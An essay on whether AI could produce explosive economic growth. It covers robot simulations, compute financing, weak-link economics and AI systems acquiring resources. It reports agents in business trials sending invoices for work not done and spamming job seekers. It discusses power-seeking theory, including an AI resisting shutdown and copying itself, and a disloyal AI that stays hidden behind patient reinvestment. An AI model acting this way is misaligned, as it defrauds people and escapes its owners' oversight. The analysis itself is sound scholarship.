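Binder finds that the growth rate would change little even if robots and chips cost ten times as much, because they are a small part of everything an industrial economy has to build. Mining is only about 1 percent of output, so more expensive minerals would not slow growth much either. A $30,000 robot that replaced labour costing $30 an hour would pay for itself after 1,000 hours, which is about six weeks of working day and night or 25 weeks at 40 hours a week. These figures exclude electricity and repairs.

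These speeds apply to an economy that is already mostly machinery, materials and energy. Growth from today's economy would be slower, because it has few robots and few of the machine tools needed to make them. In Binder's simulation of the transition, overall production takes several years to double. Electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in the next two, while robot production rises from almost nothing to roughly tens of millions a year within a few years. Todd mentions a much larger possibility of 100 million to a billion robots a year, if the factories that now make 90 million cars a year were converted as American car plants were in the Second World War. Binder's lower figure seems more realistic, because the simulation includes competition among all industries for the same tools and builders.

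Binder calls the yearly doubling conservative, because production methods designed for human workers would improve once machines did the work. But the doubling also requires almost all output to go into expansion. Binder expects competition between countries and companies to force them to reinvest most of what they make, a political prediction that input-output tables can't support. The tables also measure physical output, so a doubling of steel, machines and power need not mean a doubling of GDP. And the estimate describes what could happen once AI can do all cognitive work, which Binder thinks current AI is not close to doing.

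### The build-out so far

The present boom shows how fast the supply of computing can grow, even while people still design and build nearly everything. Epoch AI finds that the computing power added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, put the growth of chips at 3.3-fold a year, or a doubling every seven months. Over three years, growth of 2.5-fold a year multiplies computing by 16, and growth of 3.3-fold multiplies it by 36. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the apparent slowdown is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

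Chip design and chip production both add to the growth in computing power. Broadcom shipped about 65 percent more of the AI chips it makes for Google in the third quarter of 2026 than in the quarter before, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The total computing power of these shipments doubled, so the average chip was also about a fifth more powerful.

If companies had to pay for 2.5-fold annual growth out of profit, each $50,000 chip would have to clear about $61,000 a year at the depreciation rate used above. Companies are growing faster than their profits allow because investors and lenders provide money in advance. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that American investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4 percent of GDP in early 2026, up from 0.7 percent. In June 2026, capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to overtake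 their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

Anthropic's revenue also rose, from about $9 billion a year at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at close to $40 billion a year in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. The company has to buy computing before it knows how many customers it will have, so it can easily buy too much, which would cut its profits, or too little. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic had bought too little, leaving paying customers with usage limits and outages.

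### Whether the money will run out

The Information describes capital as the main bottleneck. It quotes an estimate by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, that a gigawatt of AI data centres can cost $50 billion, and puts the investment required by 2030 at close to $7 trillion.

Anthropic's borrowing is evidence that financing is not yet a bottleneck. The company's revenue was below $9 billion a year when it announced a $50 billion building plan in November 2025. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan. Investors committed $34.5 billion to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's chips, which Anthropic leases for five years, and $15.2 billion to build data centres. Broadcom agreed to cover part of any loss on $30 billion of the chip debt, and Google gave similar support for the buildings. Most of the debt with Broadcom's protection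 pays 5.75 percent interest, while the $4.5 billion of chip debt without it pays 8.5 percent.

At these prices, chips and buildings together cost roughly $45 billion per gigawatt, close to Huang's figure. Broadcom and the lenders want to finance more than 20 gigawatts in the same way by 2028, which would cost about $900 billion. The guarantees make the loans cheaper, but they move the risk to suppliers that also depend on AI. If demand collapsed, Broadcom would lose sales and have to pay lenders at the same time.

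Total saving sets a larger limit, which no guarantee can remove. World output is a little over $100 trillion a year, and many rich countries save about a fifth of their income. If AI spending starts at $1 trillion and doubles every year, it reaches $16 trillion in four years and $32 trillion in five. If the whole world saved a fifth of its output, AI spending would absorb all of that saving between the fourth and fifth years, leaving nothing for houses, roads or other factories.

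AI will raise this limit by making the economy larger, but the effect is small unless growth is already very fast. If world output doubled before spending reached the limit, the same share of output would pay for twice as much AI, which at the assumed pace allows one extra year of growth in spending. Once spending reaches the limit, it can grow only as fast as the economy does. At 3 percent a year the investment boom would be over, whereas at 30 percent it could continue for much longer. A larger economy would therefore sustain the boom only if AI raises output a great deal within about five years, or if computing becomes cheap enough that companies no longer need to double their spending.

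Slower spending would probably slow AI progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses OpenAI's projections of its spending to 2030 and assumes that the growth rate of AI systems' time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of computing. If growth in computing halved, a horizon that had doubled every 131 days would double every 262 days instead. This assumption excludes the possibility that AI could make up for scarce chips by doing better research, which the software loop would require.

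### Electricity, building sites and chip factories

In January 2026 the world's AI chips had the computing power of more than 15 million H100s and needed over 10 gigawatts of electricity, about twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI reports that the power capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If AI's total power demand grew that fast, it would reach 160 gigawatts by the middle of 2029. The consultancy McKinsey projects that all data centres together will need about that much in 2030.

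Data centres can grow faster than the electricity supply for a while by taking a larger share of it. Later they need new power stations, and even in Binder's scenario of an all-out industrial boom, the first doubling of the electricity supply takes four years. More efficient chips would allow more computing with the same power.

Companies also need permission to build. Residents in many parts of the United States have opposed data centres over electricity bills, water and noise, and developers cancelled some projects there in 2026. The effect of a cancellation depends on how soon the chips meant for that site can be installed elsewhere. The largest data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, but a replacement site needs its own permits and a large grid connection. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic's build-out uses five sites and several developers, which lets work proceed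 at all the sites at once. Using several sites also limits the damage if one fails. Opposition would limit building much more if it spread to most of the places with spare power.

Chip making is harder to move. The most advanced AI chips depend on TSMC's factories in Taiwan and ASML's machines from the Netherlands, and Forethought also lists South Korea and Japan in the supply chain. A war, an earthquake or an export ban in one of these places could hold up the whole supply of these chips. A new chip factory takes 1.6 to 2.2 years to start production even when the equipment is available. Both chip loops would stall in the meantime, though the software loop could continue on existing chips.

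Epoch AI estimates that 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses Chinese chips, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Forethought nevertheless thinks China could play a large part if the acceleration came to depend on robots and factories, because the country already has so much industry.

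## AI systems that acquire resources for themselves

People make nearly all the spending decisions in the present AI build-out. The loop in which AI raises output and output funds more AI could also run with AI making those decisions, either for its owners or for its own goals. Suppose a firm's AI prepares tax returns. The firm rents computing for $1 million a year, customers pay it $1.5 million, and each additional dollar spent on computing would earn the same 50 percent profit.

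If people decide how to invest, they might pay half the profit to shareholders and rent more computing with the rest. The firm's computing then grows by 25 percent a year and triples in five years. Shareholders could instead stop checking the AI's purchases and tell it to make the firm as valuable as possible. The AI might then reinvest the whole profit, still using all the computing for the shareholders' benefit. Computing would grow by 50 percent a year and reach 7.6 times its original level in five years.

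An AI acting for its own ends would buy computing to pursue a goal that its owners did not intend, such as calculating ever more digits of pi. "Ends" means the goals that the system's behaviour serves, whether or not it is conscious. If the AI used a fifth of the computing for pi straight away, growth would fall to 20 percent a year. A patient AI would postpone the pi calculations and reinvest everything, so the firm would grow as fast as under an AI loyal to the shareholders.

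| Case | Who owns the firm | Who decides | Who benefits | Computing after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People decide | Shareholders | Managers | Shareholders | 3 times |
| AI invests for an owner | Shareholders | AI | Shareholders | 7.6 times |
| AI acquires for its own ends | Shareholders, on paper | AI | The AI's own goal | Up to 7.6 times |

The firm's spending alone would not reveal whether its AI was loyal or disloyal but patient until the shareholders asked for their money.

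### What the law allows

Only legal persons, such as humans and companies, can own property. AI systems generally are not legal persons. The law treats them as property, and the money they earn normally belongs to whoever operates them.

An AI can run a business even though it cannot own one. Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk* is the website of a small company that an AI operates. A human opened the accounts, because the AI could not legally deal with the bank, and gave it a prepaid card with $100 on it. The AI decides what to build, what to charge and where to look for customers. In a larger company, an AI could control billions of dollars in the same way while people held all the shares.

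Ownership would still matter if shareholders noticed a problem, because a court could give them back control of the accounts. It would matter less if they couldn't understand what the AI was doing, or if the business would collapse without it. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) treats the question of what institutions markets with AI agents would need as an open one for economists.

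### Korinek's economy of humans and machines

Economists usually treat people as agents, who work and consume, and machines as objects that people invest in. Korinek (2019), in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, describes both in the same terms. Humans and machines each supply work, and each absorb resources that maintain them, improve them or add to their number. Humans absorb food, for example, and machines absorb electricity. Both populations follow the same kind of rule:

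N′ = G(x) × N

N is the current population, N′ is the population in the next period, and x is the amount of resources each member absorbs. G is above 1 when members absorb more than they need for upkeep. This is the old Malthusian loop, but with two populations sharing one economy.

Korinek estimates that in 2018 human consumption made up 68 percent of American GDP, machines absorbed 18 percent as investment, and people and machines shared the 17 percent that the government spent. (The figures add up to more than 100 percent because of rounding and imports.) Korinek thinks the figure for machines is much too low, because most of what AI absorbs counts as a business expense rather than investment. But investment also includes new houses, which are for people.

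Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, analyzes an economy in which people and machines both depend on a fixed supply of land and energy. Suppose these fixed inputs have a weight of 0.3 in production and people live at subsistence. An extra worker then adds only 70 percent of what the average worker produces, because everyone else has less land and energy. Machines must therefore produce more than 1/0.7, or about 1.43, times as much as people per unit of upkeep to add more to output than their upkeep uses. Below that level, keeping machines reduces the number of people the economy can support.

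Above it, machines produce a surplus, which goes to whoever owns the land and energy. If people own all the land and energy, machines get only their upkeep. Korinek notes that the model gives the same result whether people own these machines or the machines are free but own nothing. If machines own the land and energy, they receive the surplus and people get only their upkeep.

If machines keep getting more productive, the value of human labour and the number of humans both fall towards zero in the model, unless at least one of these conditions holds:

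- People keep all the land and energy because AI has no property rights.
- AI has no use for any of the fixed inputs that people need for their own consumption.
- AI depends on some product that requires human labour.

Machines that could make more use of an acre of land or a unit of energy than people can would outbid people for it. Korinek compares this with the fate of farm horses, which lived alongside people for centuries until tractors replaced them. The comparison is limited because people, unlike horses, own almost everything now and would have to lose it before machines could displace them in the same way.

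Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, suggests that AI systems could accumulate property within the market by being more productive or more patient than people, or take it outside the market by outwitting people or using force. Computer viruses already use resources without permission.

At ordinary rates of return, AI would take a long time to catch up with people's wealth just by saving more of its income. Suppose AI holds a thousandth of all wealth and reinvests everything it earns, while people reinvest a fifth of what their wealth earns. AI would catch up after about 178 years if the return were 5 percent a year, and after about 34 years if it were 30 percent. Who held property at the start, and who was allowed to keep it, would therefore matter much more if growth were fast.

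The model's prediction about human population is its least convincing part, because births in rich countries no longer rise with income. The argument about ownership doesn't depend on that prediction.

### Whether the economy would need human customers

Korinek argues that an economy can keep growing even if people can't afford what it makes, and calls the common objection that it can't a fallacy. A mine can sell ore to a robot factory, the factory can sell robots to the mine, and each can pay with what it earns from the other. Binder's estimate of how fast industry could copy itself relies on the same possibility, since in the fastest case nobody consumes anything.

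The objection still has some force, because companies today buy machines expecting that people will eventually pay for what the machines produce. If investors stopped expecting this, they would stop ordering robots, and the mine would lose its customer. An economy without human consumers therefore needs owners who want to expand for some other reason, such as a government preparing for war or perhaps an AI with a goal that it could always pursue further.

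### Why almost any goal gives a reason to gather resources

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that nearly every sufficiently powerful AI would have a reason to acquire resources. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 talk, Omohundro (2009) gives the example of a robot built only to play chess. It can't play if someone turns it off, and more energy, matter, space and time would help it play more or better. Omohundro expected that, unless people designed it very carefully, the robot would resist being switched off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources.

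*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that many intelligent agents will probably seek resources, because resources make success more likely for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. The same is true of survival, greater intelligence and better technology. Bostrom calls this idea instrumental convergence. He adds that high intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal, so a very capable AI would not necessarily value what people value.

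Even a modest goal might not limit what an AI acquires. Bostrom imagines an AI that wants to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check that there are 32, then check again, as long as checking had no downside for it.

Bostrom also recognises limits to the argument. Acquiring more resources may not be worth the effort for an agent without advanced technology, and competitors may already hold everything within reach. The argument is therefore much stronger for a superintelligence with no rivals than for a program with a prepaid card.

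### What Turner and colleagues proved

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) expressed part of the argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They model an agent that moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. A policy is a rule for what to do in every state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible.

Suppose an agent can reach any of ten states and stay there forever, and one of those states is shutdown. To maximize its long-run average reward, the agent should go to the state with the highest reward. Across all the ways of assigning ten different rewards to the states, shutdown gets the highest reward in a tenth of them, so the optimal policy avoids shutdown in the other nine-tenths.

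The theorems extend this reasoning. They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, measured by the average reward the agent could obtain across many reward functions. When one choice keeps more options open than another, it tends to give the agent more power and to be optimal for more of the shuffles. The results rest on several assumptions:

- The number of states is finite, and the agent knows which one it is in.
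- The agent follows an optimal policy.
- The larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one.
- For the result about shutdown, the agent cares only about its long-run average reward.
- Every shuffle of the rewards counts equally.

Turner and colleagues conjecture that AI will gather resources, but only if it follows an optimal policy that values the distant future almost as much as the present, and none of the theorems proves this. They also describe an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions.

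### Objections to the argument

Real AI systems rarely follow optimal policies in complicated environments. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, addresses this by extending the results to many other ways of making decisions. The extended results apply when changing some setting, such as the reward, can redirect the system towards a different outcome. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), predicts that trained systems will tend to seek power insofar as they optimise the reward they were trained on. Critics dispute how far language models optimise that reward, so the extension answers only part of the objection.

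The philosopher David Thorstad rejects counting possible values as a way to predict behaviour. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he imagines someone who can help an old woman across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Most ways of shuffling that person's values would favour a crime, but it doesn't follow that the person narrowly avoided becoming a criminal. Neither a person's upbringing nor an AI system's training produces values at random.

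Thorstad also adds Dreamland to the setting of the theorems. Dreamland is a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If it has enough states, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there, so designers could make AI safe just by adding more harmless states. A defender can reply that a sensible agent would see all those states as much the same. But then the number of states tells us little, and the original argument about shutdown relied on that number.

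Turner and colleagues accept that designers try to choose good rewards, but say it may be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. The theorems don't measure how hard this is. I think Thorstad's objection is stronger, because the proofs leave out the process that gives an AI its goals.

An AI might also find resources useful but have stronger reasons not to take them. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank, even with no risk of being caught, because he also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law. An AI with several values might hold back for similar reasons. Self-interest could restrain it too. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that an AI unsure of winning a conflict with humanity has less reason to start one and more reason to cooperate.

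These costs could shrink as AI becomes more capable. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends a limited version of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with many different goals would tend to seek power. Without knowing an agent's goals, we often can't tell which of two options gives it more power, since a steel mill and a hospital, for example, are useful for different things. The prediction is more informative when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which would help with almost any goal.

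The objection about costs matters less for economic growth than for catastrophe. Thorstad disputes the claim that AI would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. But an AI could speed up the loop just by earning money legally and reinvesting it, which costs much less than fighting anyone.

Training might also give AI limited aims. Thorstad told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to suppose that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research. It refused, citing the harm. Even a small penalty for using resources would stop Bostrom's paperclip counter from endlessly rechecking its total. If a second check raises its confidence from 99.9 to 99.99 percent, the gain is 0.09 percent of the value of the goal, and any larger penalty makes the check not worth doing. But designers would have to build such limits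 into the system and make them hold in unfamiliar situations. A model's answer is also weak evidence of how it would act if it controlled a bank account.

### AI agents with real money

Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by letting them run businesses, installed an AI-operated vending machine at Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Anthropic described such a shop as a preliminary test of AI's ability to manage and acquire economic resources. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) found that none of the company's agents had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly intervened. The agents planned badly and often prioritized pleasing customers over making money.

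By June 2026 the vending business was doing much better. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune (2026), "I don't actually think humans can do much better." Petersson has an interest in saying so. Selling snacks in an office full of customers is also easier than finding customers for something new.

Agents have done badly at the harder task of making money from a real business. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, an agent had 24 hours and $350 to grow an existing phone app. The app went from 61 users to 66 and brought in no new revenue. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a larger test, in which seven models each received a computer, $300 and instructions to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours, they had spent about $360 on purchases and used about $2,800 worth of computing but had no revenue, so they were far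 from earning enough to rent more computing.

Newer models did no better in a test that Andon Labs published in December 2026. In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, Faisal (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece and no human help. All 15 lost money. Astra had the smallest average loss, $89, but it spent little on advertising and sold nothing. The trial lasted only about three days, though, and few businesses run by people would make a profit that quickly.

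These tests are better evidence of the agents' ability than of their motives, because people had told the agents to make money. Some agents pursued this in ways nobody had asked for. In the test with seven models, Qwen 3.8 sent strangers $12,431 in invoices for work it had not done, though Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices, and Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam. A crude instruction and poor judgment could produce this behaviour without the AI having goals of its own. Almost all the agents also chose to sleep most of the time, and one slept for more than 40 hours straight. An agent with a strong tendency to accumulate resources would probably have kept working.

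## Tasks that AI cannot do and how much they hold growth back

Many economists accept that AI may become superhuman at a great many tasks, but expect economic output to still depend on the tasks it can't do. They call these tasks weak links, because production requires them and doing more of other tasks can't make up for them. For example, an agent that can build a product in an hour but can't find a customer earns nothing. This is the strongest economic argument against explosive growth, because it holds even if AI improves as fast as its developers hope.

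Charles Jones illustrates the idea with the space shuttle Challenger, according to *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). A rubber seal failed in 1986 and destroyed the shuttle, and better engines or computers would not have prevented it.

### Why unlimited output of some tasks adds so little

The elasticity of substitution measures how well one task can replace another. It is the percentage by which people use more of a task, relative to other tasks, when its relative price falls by 1 percent. If the elasticity is 0.5 and the price of a task falls by half, people use about 41 percent more of it and spend about 29 percent less on it. When the elasticity is below 1, a task that becomes very cheap becomes a smaller part of the economy.

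Suppose output depends equally on two tasks, x and y, with an elasticity of 0.5. The formula is then:

output = 1 / (0.5/x + 0.5/y)

If x and y are both 1, output is 1. Raising x to 10 raises output to only 1.8, and even infinite x can't raise it above 2, because the term for y remains. If a task accounts for a share s of output and becomes free and unlimited, its term disappears and output grows by a factor of 1/(1−s). For other elasticities σ below 1, the factor is (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

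| Share of output that becomes free | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| 33% (cognitive work) | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 99% | 7.2 times | 100 times | 1,000,000 times |

In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply this calculation to software, which is about 2 percent of American GDP. At an elasticity of 0.5, infinitely good and free software would make the country about 2 percent richer. They also apply it to everything a remote worker could do with a computer, which they estimate at half of all labour income and a third of GDP. At their preferred elasticity of 0.3, unlimited amounts of this work would add about 19 percent to GDP.

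That figure leaves out the work that people replaced by AI could do in other jobs. If they all moved into the remaining human jobs and did them equally well, the same formula would give a gain of about 48 percent. This movement of workers also explains why Erdil and Besiroglu's earlier example gave a hundredfold gain from automating 90 percent of tasks, while the table shows only a tenfold gain. But even the 48 percent is a one-time gain, and workers could not all switch jobs immediately, since few accountants, for example, are ready to work as electricians.

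The results depend heavily on the elasticity between tasks, which nobody can observe directly. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many studies that puts the elasticity between machines and labour at 0.3, and newer estimates of 0.4 to 0.7. The elasticity between tasks should be lower, because these figures also reflect firms giving cheaper machines tasks that people used to do. Spending on computers is also evidence of an elasticity below 1. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that pays for computers fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent, because the price of computing fell faster than people found new uses for it.

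### What past automation did for growth

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a 2019 book chapter by Aghion, Jones and Jones, applies this argument to AI, which it treats as the latest stage of an automation process that has lasted at least 200 years. In their model, the remaining human tasks can keep growth from accelerating unless AI fully automates both the production of goods and the search for ideas. Benjamin Jones and X. Liu later showed why automation might leave growth steady for a long time. Giving machines more tasks raises their share of income, while making machines better and cheaper lowers it, and the two effects can cancel out.

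Jones and Tonetti tried to measure these effects. In their model, tasks substitute poorly for one another, with an elasticity of 0.3. Within a task, people and machines are perfect substitutes, and a firm uses whichever is cheaper. Automating a task therefore saves nothing at first, because the firm switches when the machine costs the same as the worker. The gain comes afterwards, because machines keep improving and people hardly do. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the productivity of machines has grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than that of people in American business. At that rate, a machine's productivity relative to a person's would roughly double in the twenty years after a firm automates a task.

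To get this number, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how many tasks businesses had automated in each decade since 1950, which no statistical agency records, so they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. For each industry, the tool listed essential tasks that existed in 1950 and that people could in principle do, such as installing windshields. It then estimated, at ten-year intervals, how much of each task machines did. By these estimates, American businesses had automated 33 percent of tasks in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. In an average year, machines took over about 1.7 percent of the tasks that people still did.

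Jones and Tonetti then asked what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no new tasks. Business productivity, meaning output beyond what extra workers and machines can explain, would have grown at least 87 percent less. Machines would have become extremely good at a third of all tasks, but the other two-thirds would have limited output, so machines' share of income would have fallen almost to zero.

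This result depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimates, which Jones and Tonetti call a heroic measurement. When they halve the rate of automation, machines' lead over people in business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and they leave the figure for lost growth blank in their table. With a lead that small, their formula would give a loss of only a few percent. The loss also depends on the assumed elasticity, rising from 57 percent at 0.1 to 134 percent at 0.5, which means productivity would have fallen.

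If the 87 percent is roughly right, most of the growth came from extending machines to new tasks, and improving them at tasks they already did added little. That would also support the optimists' view that AI could raise growth a great deal if it took over new tasks much faster than earlier machines did.

### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti next let automation feed back into research, so that machines help produce the ideas that improve machines. In one simulation, machines everywhere keep improving at the rate seen in American business since 1950, and in the other they improve as fast as in the computer industry. In the baseline, shown in the table, the share of tasks left to people approaches zero but never reaches it.

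| | Like business since 1950 | Like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Lead of machines over people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Growth later | 2.5% in 2075 | Almost 10% in 2040 |
| Strength of the feedback | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| What happens in the end | Growth of 19% a year | Infinite income just before 2060 |

As with the thresholds in earlier sections, growth explodes if the strength of the feedback is above 1. The business simulation comes so close that, by a shortcut formula in the paper, raising the initial rate of automation from 1.7 to 1.8 percent a year would be enough to pass the threshold. But passing it by so little would make hardly any difference this century. Average income in 2060 is just 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant, because weak links slow the acceleration. The 19 percent growth in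 the last row is also centuries away and assumes that population grows by 1 percent a year forever. If population grew half as fast, the 19 percent would fall to 9.5 percent.

Jones and Tonetti also tried assuming that machines can never do 3 percent of tasks. In the business simulation, this makes no visible difference for 75 years, but growth eventually falls towards 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which they assume people improve. In the computer simulation, the same 3 percent prevents income from becoming infinite.

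The figures are still changing. In a January draft, Jones and Tonetti used a slightly different definition and put machines' lead at 5 points or more in every industry they studied. By 29 March the minimum had fallen to about 3. In the fastest scenario in a July post, *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), growth reaches 13 percent in 2040, so there is probably a later version with faster growth than the March one.

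### How fast AI would have to take over tasks

With weak links, the threshold that Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calculated holds only if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. People spend less and less on the tasks that AI makes abundant, which reduces AI's effect on growth. But each task AI takes over also frees people to work on the remaining ones, which makes those less scarce. AI keeps its full effect on growth as long as this happens fast enough to offset the decline in spending.

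The formula used for the table of one-time gains implies that the share of tasks left to people must shrink by at least (1−σ) percent whenever AI labour grows by 1 percent. With AI labour doubling every year, AI must take over at least 29 percent of the remaining tasks each year if the elasticity σ is 0.5, or 38 percent if it is 0.3. After 1950, American businesses automated 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year, and even the computer industry automated only 4.2 percent.

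Any task that AI can never do, however small, eventually breaks this condition. If people must always do 3 percent of the work, their share stops shrinking once it reaches 3 percent, while AI labour keeps growing. From then on, extra AI adds less and less, and growth falls towards the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks.

Still, an economy could become very rich before that happened. In Jones and Tonetti's model, people do 19 percent of tasks today and earn 58 percent of income. If AI took over all but 3 percent of tasks and did unlimited work on them, output per person would rise about 18-fold, even at an elasticity of 0.3. That would mean growth of 10 percent a year if it took 30 years, but less than 3 percent a year if it took a century. *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which bottlenecks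 eventually limit growth, but it can stay in double digits for years or decades while automation proceeds. Potlogea and Ho also report that growth in GATE passes 30 percent once AI does roughly 50 to 70 percent of tasks, and that stricter bottlenecks usually don't prevent an acceleration. But GATE can't be used to judge whether some tasks will never be automated, because it assumes that all of them eventually will be.

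Critics of Jones and Tonetti mostly accept the idea of weak links but dispute how fast automation will happen. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that nothing in their model is specific to AI, so it is unlikely to persuade anyone who expects AI to differ from earlier machines. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, because it has automation happening sooner than in any of Jones's scenarios.

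A calculation based partly on rates considered in *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (Barak, 2025) shows how much the speed of automation matters. If AI takes over 75 percent of the remaining tasks each year, the share left to people falls to a tenth of its starting level in less than two years. At 9 percent a year, this takes about 24 years, and at 1.7 percent, the rate for American business, it takes about 135. The fastest rate means the remaining tasks halve every six months, which is how quickly AI has been improving on some tests.

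Charles Jones argues that progress in computers would have misled people into expecting much faster growth too. In remarks quoted in *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, he notes that a desktop machine has about 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s. "But you and I are not 100 million times more productive", he says. Growth stayed at about 2 percent as computers improved. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones adds that a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert.

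This is a good warning against judging AI by a single measure of power, but it is weaker as a forecast. Computers improved enormously at tasks they already did, whereas AI is rapidly extending the range of tasks machines can do. Jones and Tonetti's results show that these two kinds of progress have very different effects. The weakest part of their forecast is therefore its reliance on the speed of past automation. Test scores are not a good replacement, because the model counts a task as automated only when firms stop using people to do it.

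Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that the two groups remain far apart even when they have an incentive to find common ground, and suggests that their prior beliefs are the cause. Someone who starts from 150 years of steady growth will choose a very different speed from someone who starts from recent progress in AI, and the model is little help in deciding which is right.

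### Whether the economy would change quickly enough

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept almost all of the AI optimists' view of the technology, including that its capabilities are exploding. But they consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline, which would still be more than double the usual American rate.

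Moll and Imas recommend thinking about how high incomes will be before thinking about growth rates. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7 percent a year. At 16.6 percent, it would be ten times as large after 15 years and a hundred times as large after 30. They expect this to lead most people to give lower answers. The arithmetic is useful, but it doesn't show which answers are right, because almost anyone in 1700 would have called today's incomes absurd.

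They also agree that standard growth models predict explosive growth if machines replace labour. Their objection is that such predictions depend on five assumptions, which would all have to hold in practice:

1. AI automates work quickly throughout the economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things AI automates.
3. Somebody buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber attacks don't destroy much economic value.
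5. AI automates research, so technology improves explosively.

#### Fast automation

The slow adoption of electricity is the usual reason to doubt the first assumption. Edison had built generating stations in London and New York by 1881, but *The Beautiful Bottleneck* notes that most factories still ran on steam in the early 1900s. A steam factory had one giant engine that turned a shaft running through several floors. Replacing the engine with an electric motor changed little. The large gains came only after owners redesigned the factories and the work in them. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within three months, but using a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a company around one.

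In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026), a computer scientist at Princeton, takes recursive self-improvement seriously but similarly thinks no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work. Real jobs are also messier than tests. *Take the messy job* (Owens, 2026) describes a new book by three economists who expect the messiest jobs, not the hardest, to survive AI.

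Barak replies that the messiness of real tasks may reduce the length of task AI can handle by a fixed proportion without changing how fast that length grows. Suppose AI can manage real tasks only a quarter as long as those it completes in tests. If the length doubles every 131 days, as METR's measure has, AI needs two more doublings to catch up, which takes less than nine months. The argument fails if the proportional gap widens as tasks get longer, which is plausible for work that involves many people and months of waiting.

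New companies can also avoid part of the delay because they have no old factory to redesign, and AI could help established companies plan the change. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, Tamay Besiroglu points out that poorer countries have often grown at double-digit rates while catching up with richer ones, which shows that a society can build and reorganise that quickly. But they could copy factories and institutions that already worked elsewhere, and there is not yet an economy run on AI labour to copy.

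If every industry adopted AI exactly ten years after it became available, growth would arrive ten years late but be just as fast. Uneven adoption is a greater problem because it spreads the gains over more years, and the industries that adopt first gain less while they still depend on the slow ones.

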